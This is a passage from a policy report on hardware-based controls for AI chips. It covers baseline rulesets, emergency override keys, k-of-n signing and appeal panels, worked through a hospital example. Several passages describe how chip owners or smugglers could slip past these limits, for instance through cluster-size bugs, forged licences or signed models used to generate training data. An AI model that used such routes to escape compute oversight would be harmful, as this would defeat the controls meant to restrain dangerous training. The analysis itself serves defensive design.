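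The protection would therefore cover deliberate refusals as well as accidents. If the authority withheld the hospital's licence over a dispute with the hospital's government, the scans could continue. Aarne and Petrie add that nobody could use the system to censor small AI models everywhere, since any computation would be allowed at a small enough scale.

One part of the baseline would exempt small, isolated clusters. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a cluster could count as small if it cannot do anything highly dangerous, or if a malicious actor could easily get the same computing power from unrestricted chips. They accept that some small computations could be dangerous, but consider it largely futile to restrict them.

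The guarantee processors would have to confirm which chips belong to the cluster. They would also have to check that little data can leave it, or an owner could join many small clusters into a large one. The owner could run anything on the cluster once both checks passed.

Such an exemption could cover a cluster of up to about 79 chips if the authority would tolerate 10²⁴ operations a year from an unlicensed cluster and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The hospital's 64 chips would qualify. If it bought another 32, it would lose the exemption unless it split the 96 chips into two separate clusters.

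A limit of one megabyte per second on outgoing data would probably not slow the hospital's work. If each analysis produced a one-megabyte result, 18 results a minute would come to 0.3 megabytes a second. At that limit, sending a full set of updates for the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 39 hours. Even if the developer cut the traffic to a hundredth, each exchange would take 23 minutes. The limit has to be this tight because some training already works over ordinary internet connections.

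The other part of the baseline would allow particular jobs on clusters of any size. An authority would sign a workload in advance as safe, such as a specific AI model with specific safeguards or a commonly used simulation. The chip would presumably compare a digital fingerprint of the program with the signed one before running it. The input could change every day, but any change to the program would produce a different fingerprint and require a new signature.

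Petrie and colleagues note that if authorities signed most of the popular models and other common workloads, most chips intended for inference could always run without an operating licence. Owners would apply for one only to develop something new. Never needing a licence would protect a hospital better than any grace period, because it couldn't lose its service when a renewal went missing.

A baseline could also make it less dangerous for states to disagree about the next flexHEG update. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the baseline were generous enough, states might not need a separate way to extend the old rules. States might also accept majority votes more readily if they could fall back on the baseline when they disliked a new rule. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

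### A hospital, a weather model and a new research code

The table applies both designs to three users who lost their licences through no fault of their own. The research code is a new simulation that a university group wants to run on 2,000 chips for 30 days. All entries are calculations or inferences from the examples above.

| Work | Limit on bandwidth | Half speed | 1% speed | Baseline ruleset |
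|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital service on 64 chips | No effect if the chips form one group | Backlog grows all day | Only the most urgent images | Protected as a small cluster |
| Two-hour weather forecast on several groups of chips | Almost 10 hours | 4 hours | More than 8 days | Protected if an authority has signed this version |
| New research code on 2,000 chips | Depends on how much data the chips exchange | 60 days | More than 8 years | Unprotected |

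The hospital does best under the baseline if it owns its chips. If it rented them in a large commercial data centre, it would need a signature for its scanning model unless the provider sealed off a small cluster for it. A widely used model would probably get a signature sooner than a specialised model for a rare disease.

The weather service depends entirely on the signature. Its programmers might improve the model several times a year, and each new version would be unprotected until an authority signed it. The service could keep the last signed version ready and switch to it when a licence failed, so that forecasts would still arrive on time, though they might be slightly worse.

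The research code is left unprotected because it needs too many chips for the exemption and is too new for any authority to have signed it in advance. If the project consists of many independent runs, the group could divide them among small clusters, but that won't work for a single simulation that needs all 2,000 chips at once.

For this group, a moderate slowdown is the gentler remedy. Nobody needs the results urgently, so it is only a nuisance if a month's work takes two months. However, a secret training run can also tolerate delay, and the guarantee processor may have difficulty distinguishing it from legitimate research because both are large, unfamiliar programs that no authority has approved. A rule that let the research code continue at half speed would let the training run do the same.

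An authority could combine the designs, so that a chip without a licence would run signed jobs and small-cluster work at full speed and slow down everything else. The hospital would avoid the growing backlog, and the authority could set the slowdown for other jobs without worrying about the live services that the baseline covers.

### What could go wrong with a baseline

A chip with Petrie's embedded off-switches couldn't apply a baseline, because its security blocks don't examine the job or the cluster. A baseline also wouldn't help if a false tamper alarm had destroyed the chip's circuits. Even for a working flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult technically in early versions, though designers could perhaps add one later.

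The main difficulty is that mistakes in the baseline would be hard to fix. An owner who benefits from a flaw could ignore the update that fixes it, because the chip would keep working without the new rules. If a bug let 10,000 chips pass as 157 separate clusters the size of the hospital's, for example, their owner could let the licences lapse on purpose and train a large model under rules meant for small users.

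The signed programs could contain similar flaws. Some simulation software runs scripts that the user supplies, so signing such a program might permit almost anything. Reviewers would have to check for this before signing, since they couldn't withdraw approval afterwards.

One response is to start with a narrow baseline and widen it. Aarne and Petrie describe a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive and owners install an update only if it gives them more options. Applied to a baseline, this would let the authority correct a rule that was too strict, because owners would install the correction, but it would not fix a rule that was too loose. Starting with a narrow baseline would also give the hospital less protection in the early years, when faults in the new system would probably be most common.

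An approved model could later turn out to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not understand a model's full potential for misuse until long after its release. An approval that expired after, say, five years would limit the damage, but the hospital would again depend on renewals, though much less often.

An unlicensed data centre could also help develop a new model without breaking the baseline if it ran an approved model at large scale to generate training data, a use IFP describes. Reviewers might miss this risk if they looked only at the approved model. A cap on cluster size for signed models would reduce the risk, but it would also affect large commercial services.

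A baseline would also weaken export controls. A smuggled chip would keep much of its value to a buyer if it could still run popular models, or any work in a small cluster, whereas one that stopped completely would be worth little. The authority could withdraw the baseline from chips that fail a location check, but then a broken cable or a faulty landmark could stop the hospital's chips again.

Finally, somebody has to choose what goes on the list. Petrie and colleagues warn that if each state could sign workloads for itself, it could use the signatures to escape international rules. If every state had to agree, approvals would be slower, and one state could block a rival's most popular model. Many users would ask for signatures on common programs, but the university group would have to persuade officials to review code that nobody else runs.

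The choice matters even more if large workloads are forbidden by default. Aarne and Petrie imagine that a serious AI incident might lead states to ban all workloads above a moderate size and then add exceptions, including some for important work unrelated to AI. They acknowledge that this may seem extreme. They would introduce the restricted chips gradually, starting with data centres that run only approved models, while almost all existing chips remained unrestricted. The university group could use those older chips at first, but would need an exception once they wore out.

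## Who could unlock a wrongly stopped chip in an emergency?

A chip with Petrie's embedded off-switches has no baseline ruleset to fall back on, and a grace period doesn't help once a power cut has erased the allowance. The hospital's chips then stay off until somebody authorises them to work again. An override key is a signing key that can authorise them outside the normal renewal process. Nobody has built such an override for AI chips, but published designs contain most of the parts, and hospitals have long used a similar arrangement for medical records.

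In a licence-based design, an emergency override can be an ordinary licence issued through a faster process. The chip checks the signature in the same way whether or not there is an emergency, so the manufacturer doesn't need to build in a hidden password. Only the authority would have to work differently, by keeping a duty officer on call at weekends to sign a licence that lasts perhaps two days instead of seven.

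### From a phone call to a working chip

Suppose a storm cuts the hospital's power and network on a Saturday night, and only the power comes back. A safe emergency procedure for restoring the chips might have eight steps:

1. **Request.** The technician contacts the authority from a mobile phone. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, suggests email or a web portal for ordinary applications. An emergency line is an inference.
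2. **Identification.** The technician sends the chips' device IDs, as in the firmware design, and the authority compares them with its register. It should also call the hospital back on a number it already has, though no published design mentions this.
3. **Statement of need.** The technician explains which service has stopped and how long the repair will take. Petrie would let the authority ask for the owner, purpose and location. The question about urgency is borrowed from medical records.
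4. **Signature.** One or more key holders sign the licence, as in every licence-based design.
5. **Limited restoration.** The chips start again with a small allowance. Petrie's licences can limit only the amount of computing, but a flexHEG could also limit the kind of work, because Petrie and colleagues describe licences for particular actions.
6. **Automatic expiry.** The chips stop when the allowance runs out, unless a normal licence has arrived. This is also part of the published designs.
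7. **Log.** The authority records who asked, who signed and why. Petrie suggests, as future work, that security blocks could keep a tamper-resistant record of the computing they allowed, and Petrie and Aarne want guarantee processors to have room for months of logs. A separate log of emergency licences is an inference.
8. **Later review.** Somebody who didn't sign the licence checks whether the need was real. The chip designs don't include this step, which also comes from medical records.

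Identifying the chips is harder with Petrie's 2025 design, because its main type of security block sends out a random number that doesn't reveal which chip it came from. A smuggler could call on the same night, claim to be the hospital and submit numbers from stolen chips. One of Petrie's alternative blocks avoids this by combining a permanent block ID with a counter. A licence for the hospital's block would then work only on that block, so it wouldn't unlock the stolen chips. With random numbers, the authority would probably want an attestation from another part of the chip.

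In the firmware design, the duty officer also has to choose the right licence number. Suppose the chips were using licence 43 when the power failed, and number 44 is still undelivered. If the officer issues the emergency licence as number 45, the chips will reject number 44 when it arrives. The authority can replace number 44 with number 46, but only if its routine system has a record of the emergency licence. Otherwise the chips may stop again two days later.

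A two-day licence carries little risk when the fleet is small. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the hospital's 64 chips could perform about 4.4 × 10²¹ operations in that time, or 0.04% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. A fleet of 10,000 chips could reach about 7% of the threshold in the same time. It seems reasonable to let one duty officer approve the hospital's request and to require more signatures for the larger fleet.

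### Who should hold the keys?

The owner could respond fastest, but an owner with a signing key could issue unlimited licences, which would remove the limit. A safer option is to give the owner a single emergency licence in advance. With the firmware design, each weekly renewal could come with a two-day emergency licence on a memory stick, which the hospital would keep in a safe and have to justify using. Because the chip uses licences in numerical order, loading the next weekly licence would cancel the old emergency one, so the hospital couldn't build up a stock. It could still cheat by using the extra two days every week without reporting it. To catch this, the authority would need the chip to report every licence it had used, not just the number of the latest one.

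This arrangement is an inference from Petrie's design, and it wouldn't work with the 2025 version, which can't store licences for later.

A chip manufacturer already has servers that could distribute licences, but Petrie argues that it probably shouldn't decide who gets one. Manufacturers have a conflict of interest, since refusing a customer could bring bad publicity. The pressure to approve a doubtful request would presumably be greatest in an emergency, such as when the customer is a hospital. In Petrie's arrangement, the regulator decides and signs the licence, and the manufacturer only delivers it, so the manufacturer can't approve one, even by accident.

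The manufacturer still keeps a lot of power. In the firmware design, it signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so it could release a version with a different key or no limit. Petrie warns that an attacker could steal the manufacturer's signing key or get an employee to introduce a backdoor. Careful rules for the override keys would offer little protection if the signing key were easy to steal.

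A single government agency holding the override key would be easy to contact and to hold responsible, but it could refuse to use the key. If a hospital's chips stopped because its government had quarrelled with the agency's government, a key held by that agency would be useless. Aarne and Petrie warn that licences for individual devices give a government much more power over individual users, which it could abuse.

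One proposal for flexHEGs is to accept an operating licence from any one of several major states. A hospital's wrongly stopped chips would then stay off only if all of those states refused to license them. This is good protection against a political refusal or a failure at one agency, but it also lets any of those states license its own secret data centre. The rule would still restrain a smuggler whom none of them wanted to help.

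The any-one rule also makes missing chips harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a state says some of its chips have disappeared, withholding their licences could reassure its rivals that nobody is using them. Under the any-one rule, every state with a key would have to show that it had issued no licence. Petrie and colleagues note that this is technically harder than proving that a licence exists. For firmware updates, Petrie and Aarne think such proof would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the signing key.

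Petrie and colleagues also consider requiring signatures from all the states or from a majority. Both are forms of k-of-n approval, where any *k* of *n* named key holders must sign.

### How many signatures should an override need?

Petrie and Aarne give a short program for checking k-of-n approval of firmware updates, and the same check could work for licences. The guarantee processor goes through the signatures one at a time. It skips signatures from unknown signers and repeats from the same signer, then checks the rest against its stored public keys. It accepts the update as soon as it has counted *k* valid signatures.

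Suppose five people hold keys, and each answers an emergency call within an hour with probability 0.9. If their answers are independent, the chance that at least three respond is:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five respond. The same formula gives the risk that a thief collects the *k* keys needed to forge an override, assuming the thief has a 0.01 probability of stealing each key over some period.

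| Signatures required out of five | Chance of getting them within an hour | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 4.9% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.001% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.000005% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00000001% |

Requiring signatures from all five key holders would be a poor choice, because two emergencies in five would go unanswered for more than an hour. Accepting a signature from any one of them is fast, but it makes key theft about five times as likely as with a single key holder, since a thief has five places to try.

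The main choice is between requiring two signatures and requiring three. In 1,000 emergencies, a three-of-five rule would leave about nine owners waiting longer than an hour, while a two-of-five rule would usually leave none or one. But requiring three makes a successful theft about 100 times less likely. Most owners could probably tolerate a slightly longer wait, so three looks better for large fleets. For a two-day licence covering 64 chips, two signatures or even one may be enough.

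A chip with a guarantee processor could apply different rules to different licences. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for a whole-system update than for a small change to one setting. But a single key holder could issue one small licence after another, so the chip would have to count them, keep that count through a restart, and refuse more until a normal licence arrived. The main security block in Petrie's 2025 design has no permanent memory for this, so the authority would have to rely on its own records.

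The figures in the table assume that the key holders fail independently, which is optimistic. If there is also a 2% chance that a storm, a public holiday or a failed phone network makes all five unreachable, the chance of getting three signatures within an hour drops from 99.1% to about 97.2%. Recruiting more key holders could not raise it above 98%. Holders in different countries and time zones would help more than additional holders in the same building.

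A shared weakness matters even more for theft. If all five holders keep their keys in the same model of security device, a 0.1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw exposing every key raises the risk of at least three being stolen from 0.001% to about 0.1%. The five holders might also report to the same minister, who could order three of them to sign.

Petrie also recommends a quorum of independent parties for the 2025 design, so that no one party can use the authority's keys alone. Cryptographers can split a private key into shares so that any three of five holders jointly produce one ordinary signature. Each security block could then check that signature with one public key, without having to count signatures. If a holder leaves, the others can create new shares without changing the chip. But they have to trust that enough old shares have been destroyed, because any three of them could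 still produce a valid signature.

### Break-glass access to medical records

Hospitals face a similar problem when a doctor urgently needs a record that the computer system blocks. "Break-glass" access lets the doctor override the restriction, like breaking the glass on a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual conditions, which are a mandatory justification, an automatic log and a later review.

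In the United States, rules under the health privacy law HIPAA require an emergency procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information. These rules, published in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, also require a unique name or number for each user and a way to record and examine activity. Hospitals can choose their own method and don't have to use a break-glass button. Some use the button as an extra barrier, for example around their own employees' records. According to the American Medical Association's guide *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the HIPAA privacy rule doesn't specifically require this for all such records.

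The best evidence on how people use these overrides comes from São João Hospital Center in Porto, Portugal. Portuguese law restricts genetic information to certain specialists, so in May 2009 the hospital added a warning that appeared when anyone else tried to open a genetic report. The user had to give a reason to continue. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues examined the logs up to December 2012 in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*.

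Users outside the authorised group made 5,608 attempts. After seeing the warning, they went ahead in 3,071 cases (55%) and gave up in the other 2,537. Before the hospital introduced the warning, every such attempt had succeeded. The warning seems to have stopped a lot of casual access, although the logs don't record how many of the people who gave up had a good reason to look.

The override was also common, because about nine in ten attempts to open a genetic report came from people outside the authorised group. Around 40% of those who went ahead chose urgency as their reason, and 27% said they belonged, or should have belonged, to the authorised group. One user typed that they had requested the patient's exam 124 times. These people may well have needed the reports. Ferreira and colleagues counted overrides without establishing whether any were misuse, and they suggest the hospital's access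 rules might not match how its staff work.

Other hospital logs show the same pattern. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006) found that staff at one hospital used exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites figures from Norway, where staff had authorised themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The two papers may draw on the same data, so they may not be independent evidence.

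An authority for AI chips should expect something similar if its ordinary rules fit badly. A hospital that needs an emergency licence every month probably has a faulty meter, an unreliable network or an error in the register, and another two-day licence won't fix any of these. Frequent overrides would also make a dishonest request harder to spot.

The comparison has limits, because a doctor can break the glass alone and see the record at once, while the procedure above requires the hospital to persuade a key holder first. That makes misuse harder but adds a delay. The emergency licence on a memory stick is closer to breaking the glass. The harm from misuse also differs, since an improper look at a medical record can't be undone, but the authority can limit in advance how much computing a dishonest owner gets.

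### The security case against emergency keys

Computer security experts have long opposed special keys for emergencies. Their best-known argument is *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 report by Harold Abelson and fourteen other specialists. They were responding to demands that technology companies give police a way to read encrypted messages and data, which they called exceptional access. They argued that such access would add complexity, and therefore new flaws, to systems that are already hard to secure, and that whoever held the keys would become a valuable target for attackers. They added that companies would have to abandon good practices such as deleting encryption keys after use, and that it was unclear which governments should have access.

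The point about deleting keys hardly applies to a chip licence. A thief who stole a police access key could use it to read years of stored messages, but a licence key only permits computing and decrypts nothing. Its theft would not expose the hospital's scans, but it would put at risk the people who relied on the limit to prevent dangerous training runs.

The other objections are harder to dismiss. Supporters of an override can reply that a licence scheme already depends on signing keys, so attackers have a valuable target with or without an emergency procedure. This is a good reply if the duty officer uses the routine key, because the chip then needs no new key or code. But such an override fails when the routine key is unavailable or the authority refuses to use it, which is when the hospital most needs help from somebody else.

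A separate override key solves this problem but weakens security somewhat. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing the routine key, adding one override key with the same risk raises the chance of forged licences to about 2%. An override that needs three of five such keys raises it to only about 1.001%. Both figures assume that the thefts are independent. The calculation also ignores possible mistakes in the extra code for counting signatures, so the experts' worry about complexity still applies.

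Aarne and Petrie recommend an open design, with a detailed international review in which the designers justify each choice. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. An override that uses published keys and the normal licence check would be much easier to review than a hidden one. States that distrusted the authority might still object to its keys, but they would know who held them.

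Deciding which governments should have access is no easier for chips than for messages. A hospital abroad might want its own government to hold an override key, but the exporting country might fear that this government would use the key to escape export controls. A rule that lets any one keyholder unlock a chip favours the hospital's government, while a rule that requires a majority favours the exporting country if its allies hold most of the keys.

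### When a key is stolen or lost

If someone steals the authority's key, they can license chips that should be off, but honest owners can keep using their genuine licences. If the authority loses every copy of the key, honest owners' chips stop. Backups make this loss less likely but give thieves more copies to steal.

Suppose each copy or share of the key has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen, all independent. Keeping three full copies instead of one cuts the risk of losing them all to 0.0001%, but raises the risk that a thief gets at least one to 3%. Splitting the key among five holders so that any three can sign puts both risks at about 0.001%, because the authority loses the key only if three shares are destroyed, and a thief needs three shares to use it. This is a strong argument for k-of-n approval, even if emergencies are rare.

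Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft exposes only one batch. Splitting a million chips into 20 batches would still leave 50,000 exposed to a single stolen key, five times the number the design aims to protect. Keeping each batch below 10,000 would take more than 100 keys, and losing any one key would permanently disable its batch. A hospital might want chips from several batches so that one lost key couldn't stop all 64.

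How well the authority can recover from a theft depends on where the chip stores the public key. In the firmware design, an update can replace the public key, but an owner who had bought stolen licences would have no reason to install it, so the authority would need attestations to see which owners had installed it. In a flexHEG, the key holders can replace the list of authorised signers through an update, but a thief with enough keys to approve updates could replace the list first.

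Petrie's 2025 design fixes the public key in the circuit so that nobody can accidentally or deliberately set it wrongly after manufacture. But if someone stole the matching private key, it would remain valid for the rest of the chip's life.

### When the algorithm fails

Keeping private keys safe is not enough if somebody can forge signatures without them. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that each had discovered mathematical flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

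The statement doesn't name the algorithms. Two days earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that a discovery about algorithms now in use was valid, but had also declined to name them. Nobody can tell from these announcements whether any proposed chip design is affected.

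It matters whether designers can replace the algorithm a chip uses to check signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. A chip with its signature check and public key fixed in silicon couldn't make that move, though its owner might want to use it for years.

If an attacker learned to forge signatures for such a chip, the hospital would not notice, because the authority's genuine licences would still work. But anyone who knew the method could bypass the limit. K-of-n approval would not prevent this if all the holders used the same algorithm, since the attacker could forge as many signatures as the chip required. With a flexHEG, the attacker could also approve an update that blocked the hospital's allowed work.

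Petrie proposes a mix of security blocks, partly to guard against this kind of failure. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures, some secret keys shared with the authority, and some no cryptography. If a forger defeated one type, the other blocks would still refuse to work. The shared secrets would complicate an override, though, because any emergency key holder would need a copy of them to issue a complete licence, and each copy would be another target for attackers.

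A newer algorithm is not guaranteed to be secure. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with an AI model in July, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, but a designer who had built HAWK into a chip's circuits could not have removed it.

NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from Britain's cyber security agency, recommends another approach, which is to be able to change algorithms as part of the move to post-quantum cryptography. For AI chips, this favours the firmware design and flexHEGs, because an update can replace both the algorithm and the keys. But whoever can approve the replacement can also take over the limit. The approval would need a signature that an attacker couldn't forge, so the chip should have a second algorithm ready before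 the first fails.

Switching to a new signing algorithm could also stop the hospital's chips. If updated chips accept licences signed with either the old or the new algorithm for a few months, the authority can keep sending old licences to owners who haven't updated, but updated chips will also accept forged licences signed with the old algorithm. If the authority switches overnight, it protects updated chips from those forgeries, but every honest owner who missed the update needs an emergency licence signed with the old algorithm.

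## Who should review a disputed trigger, and how quickly?

An emergency licence can restart the hospital's chips for a day or two, but somebody still has to decide whether they should have stopped. Petrie leaves authorisation decisions out of the scope of the 2025 design and suggests only that national regulators or countries in an international agreement could make them.

Researchers have written far more about who may stop a chip than about how its owner could object, and no review panel for AI chips exists. The procedures suggested below are therefore inferences from draft agreements, US injunction law and three appeal systems in other fields.

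### What current proposals offer an owner

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes certified auditors, surprise inspections and software that flags a chip when it reports from an unexpected region. Its passage on enforcement goes directly from a violation to penalties such as deactivating the chip, with no step for the owner to dispute the finding.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, does include an article on disputes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, including the hospital's. Training runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at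 the site. The hospital's 64 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that figure in about four and a half days. A technical body could also pause a run that showed worrying capabilities, for as long as it thought necessary.

Only member states can use the article on disputes. A state that suspects another of breaking the agreement notifies that state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, because digital developments can spread quickly. If the explanation doesn't resolve the matter, the complaining state can turn to an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. The article sets no deadline for the council's decision.

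The hospital would therefore have to persuade its government to complain. Even then, the time limits apply to a state accused of a violation, not to the technical body that paused the hospital's work. Either council member could veto the body's order, which might free the chips quickly. But a veto requires no hearing or reasons, so the hospital would be relying on a diplomatic favour.

Two other clauses would be more useful to an owner. One lets researchers and organisations ask the technical body to clarify which research the agreement restricts, which might prevent some disputes. The other lets the body's director change certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. The draft does not put this time limit on its own pause orders, but a chip authority could apply it to stops, so that an official's order would lapse unless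 a reviewer confirmed it.

An online forum post proposing compute thresholds mentions an appeal by the developer. Inspectors could pause a large training run if they saw signs of danger, and the developer would have "due process" to seek permission to continue. The inspectors would have to have no past or present conflict of interest with the developer. The proposal does not specify who would hear the appeal, how soon, or what each side would have to prove.

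### A technical check in hours, a legal decision in weeks

Many disputes depend on a simple fact, such as whether a licence carried the right device ID, which an engineer can check in a few hours. Other disputes are about what a rule means, such as whether a cancer detector qualifies for a medical exemption, and both sides need time to prepare their arguments. If one panel handled every dispute at the slower pace, a hospital might wait weeks for someone to find a mistyped device ID.

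The table suggests how an authority could divide the work. The deadlines are only illustrations.

| | Technical check | Legal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Question | Did the mechanism work properly and use correct information? | Did the rules allow the work or entitle the owner to a licence? |
| Who may ask | The chips' owner or operator | Also anyone the stop directly harms, such as a customer who rents the chips |
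| Who sits | One engineer accepted by each side, and a neutral third if they disagree | Three people independent of the official who ordered the stop |
| Who must prove what | The authority produces the reading that caused the stop; the owner gives access to the chips | The authority shows that a violation is more likely than not; the owner accounts for the disputed work |
| Possible orders | Issue a licence, correct a record or repeat a check | Restore or replace chips, correct a detector or award compensation |

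With a grace period of several days, the engineers could finish before anything stops.

The deadline also depends on how many flags the engineers have to check. In the earlier example, with 10 forbidden jobs among 10,000 a day, the better detector would produce about 19 flags a day. If owners disputed them all and two engineers each spent two hours on every dispute, the authority would need about ten engineers. The less accurate detector would produce 316 flags a day and require about 158 engineers. Paying the extra engineers might use up whatever the authority saved by buying that detector.

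The draft treaty contains a useful rule for choosing the engineers. When one state requests an inspection of a suspected site in another, both must approve the inspectors. A chip authority and an industry association could similarly agree on a list of engineers in advance, so that they wouldn't have to negotiate over names while the hospital's chips were off.

The burden of proof should reflect what each side knows. The authority knows how its detector works and how often it makes mistakes, while the hospital knows what its chips were doing, so it seems fair for the authority to explain the flag before the hospital has to explain the job. The flag alone shouldn't be enough to establish a violation, because in the example above a flag from the better detector would be right only 47% of the time. But if the authority explained the flag and the hospital then refused every reasonable way of checking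 the job, the panel could count the refusal against the hospital.

A ruling in the hospital's favour also has no effect on a chip until somebody signs a licence. The authority might delay signing, particularly if the panel had just found it at fault. If the panel held its own override key, the hospital wouldn't depend on the authority to carry out the ruling.

The panel should be able to correct the detector as well as restore one owner's chips. If scanning software at one hospital sets off a false alarm, the same software will probably do so at others. Without a general correction, each hospital would have to prove the same thing in its own appeal.

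### Evidence that keeps patient data private

Suppose a detector mistakes the hospital's scan analysis for a training run. The hospital could hand over its software and a week of scans, but this would expose its patients' data and perhaps its software supplier's trade secrets. Attestation, signed records, partial re-running and an account of all chip time would reveal less.

Attestation could let a third party confirm that a specific scanning model produced a specific output. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes a method based on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps data private and can sign statements about the software running there. NVIDIA documents the necessary feature for the H100, but none of the four commercial services in the survey offered it through their standard interfaces. A hospital that owned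 its chips would therefore be more likely to obtain this evidence than one that sent its scans to such a service. In both cases, the evidence would cover only that output and not the chips' other work that day.

A flexHEG could attest to a broader claim. For example, Petrie and colleagues suggest proving that a model's training used less than a stated amount of computing without revealing the exact figure. This would help in a dispute over a cap, but would be of little use if the hospital complained that the guarantee processor had miscounted.

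Signed records could show what went into a job. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file used in a training job. A trusted computer could compare the hospital's files with the recorded hashes, so the panel would never have to see a scan. But the prototype signs every record with one key pair managed by the platform, so anyone with the private key could sign a false record. The records also can't show that the hospital ran no other jobs.

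Re-running part of a job tests whether the record is true. In the system described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the company that trains a model saves hashes and intermediate results during training. A customer can later choose a few training steps and model layers to check. A trusted execution environment first checks that nobody has altered the saved data, then repeats that part of the work and compares the results. The hospital would have to save this data before any dispute arose, because it couldn't recreate it afterwards.

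The results may also differ slightly even when everyone is honest. *OVIG* (2026) explains that exact repetition is difficult with software optimised for fast training, and proposes accepting differences up to a limit found by experiment. A cheat might be able to hide a small change within that limit. Even a perfect match would confirm only the job the owner had declared.

An account of all chip time helps to rule out undeclared jobs. The hospital's 64 chips have 10,752 chip-hours in a week. If the hospital can document 10,500 of them, 252 remain unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, that is enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or less than 4% of the threshold at which monitoring of a training run would begin under the draft treaty. The panel could clear the hospital of secretly running a large job that week without finding out what happened in those hours. A company with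 10,000 chips and the same share of unexplained time could have performed about 5.7 × 10²² operations, almost six times the threshold, so it would need to explain more of its chip use.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for large data centres that would hash all the data entering and leaving them. It is still a design, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The inspector would keep the hashes and the owner would keep the data. In a dispute, the inspector would choose hashes at random, and the owner would send the matching data to a secure facility that could re-run the work without showing it to the inspector.

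Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3%. The device monitors only connections to the outside world, so it would make the results of a hidden job harder to smuggle out but wouldn't directly reveal the job. The owner would have to store the data for as long as the agreement required, which could conflict with a hospital's duty to delete old patient records.

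The panel needs at least one record from a source other than the mechanism in dispute. A signature proves which device produced a log and that nobody has changed it since, but if a faulty meter counted every operation twice, its signed log would be authentic but wrong. Kimpson points out that an inspector can measure a chip's power use from outside, and Ansari reports that cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for purposes such as billing. These records would help a hospital that rented its chips, but a hospital that owned them would have to rely on its own meters.

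A separate record can still lead the panel to repeat the original mistake. If the detector flagged the scans because their power use resembled training, an outside power meter would show the same pattern. The panel would learn more by re-running part of the job.

### Should the chips run during the appeal?

The panel will often have to decide whether to restore the chips before it knows who is right. US judges face the same problem when somebody asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the trial. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a dispute between a maker of surgical staplers and its distributor, argued that a judge should choose whichever course minimises the cost of being mistaken. His formula weighs the two possible mistakes in the same way as the earlier rule for setting an alarm threshold. Applied to a stopped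 chip, it becomes:

restore the chip if *p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

This time *p* is the probability that the owner's appeal is right, *S* is the harm from a wrongful stop, and *C* is the harm from letting the chip run if the owner is wrong. *S* and *C* include only harm done before the final decision that a later payment couldn't repair, so the cost of idle chips matters less if the hospital can recover it afterwards. Posner would add harm to third parties, which for a hospital means its patients.

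Suppose the hospital has moved its chips to a permitted location, but the register is out of date and the authority suspects smuggling. The panel thinks there is a 90% chance that the hospital is right, and needs ten days to decide. It estimates that ten days of delayed diagnoses would do $500,000 of harm to patients. If the hospital is wrong, the 64 chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²² operations in that time, roughly 0.2% of the EU AI Act's threshold, and the panel estimates the resulting harm at $100,000. These figures are invented for the example. The expected harm is 0.9 × $500,000 = $450,000 from keeping the chips off and 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000 from restoring them.

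The panel should restore the chips, even if it were much less confident in the hospital, because with these harms restoration is the better choice under the formula whenever *p* is above about 17%.

In the stapler case, the distributor had to post a $5 million bond in case the injunction turned out to be a mistake. A chip panel could ask a large company for a similar bond. It could also issue a small usage allowance and renew it every few days, which would limit the harm directly.

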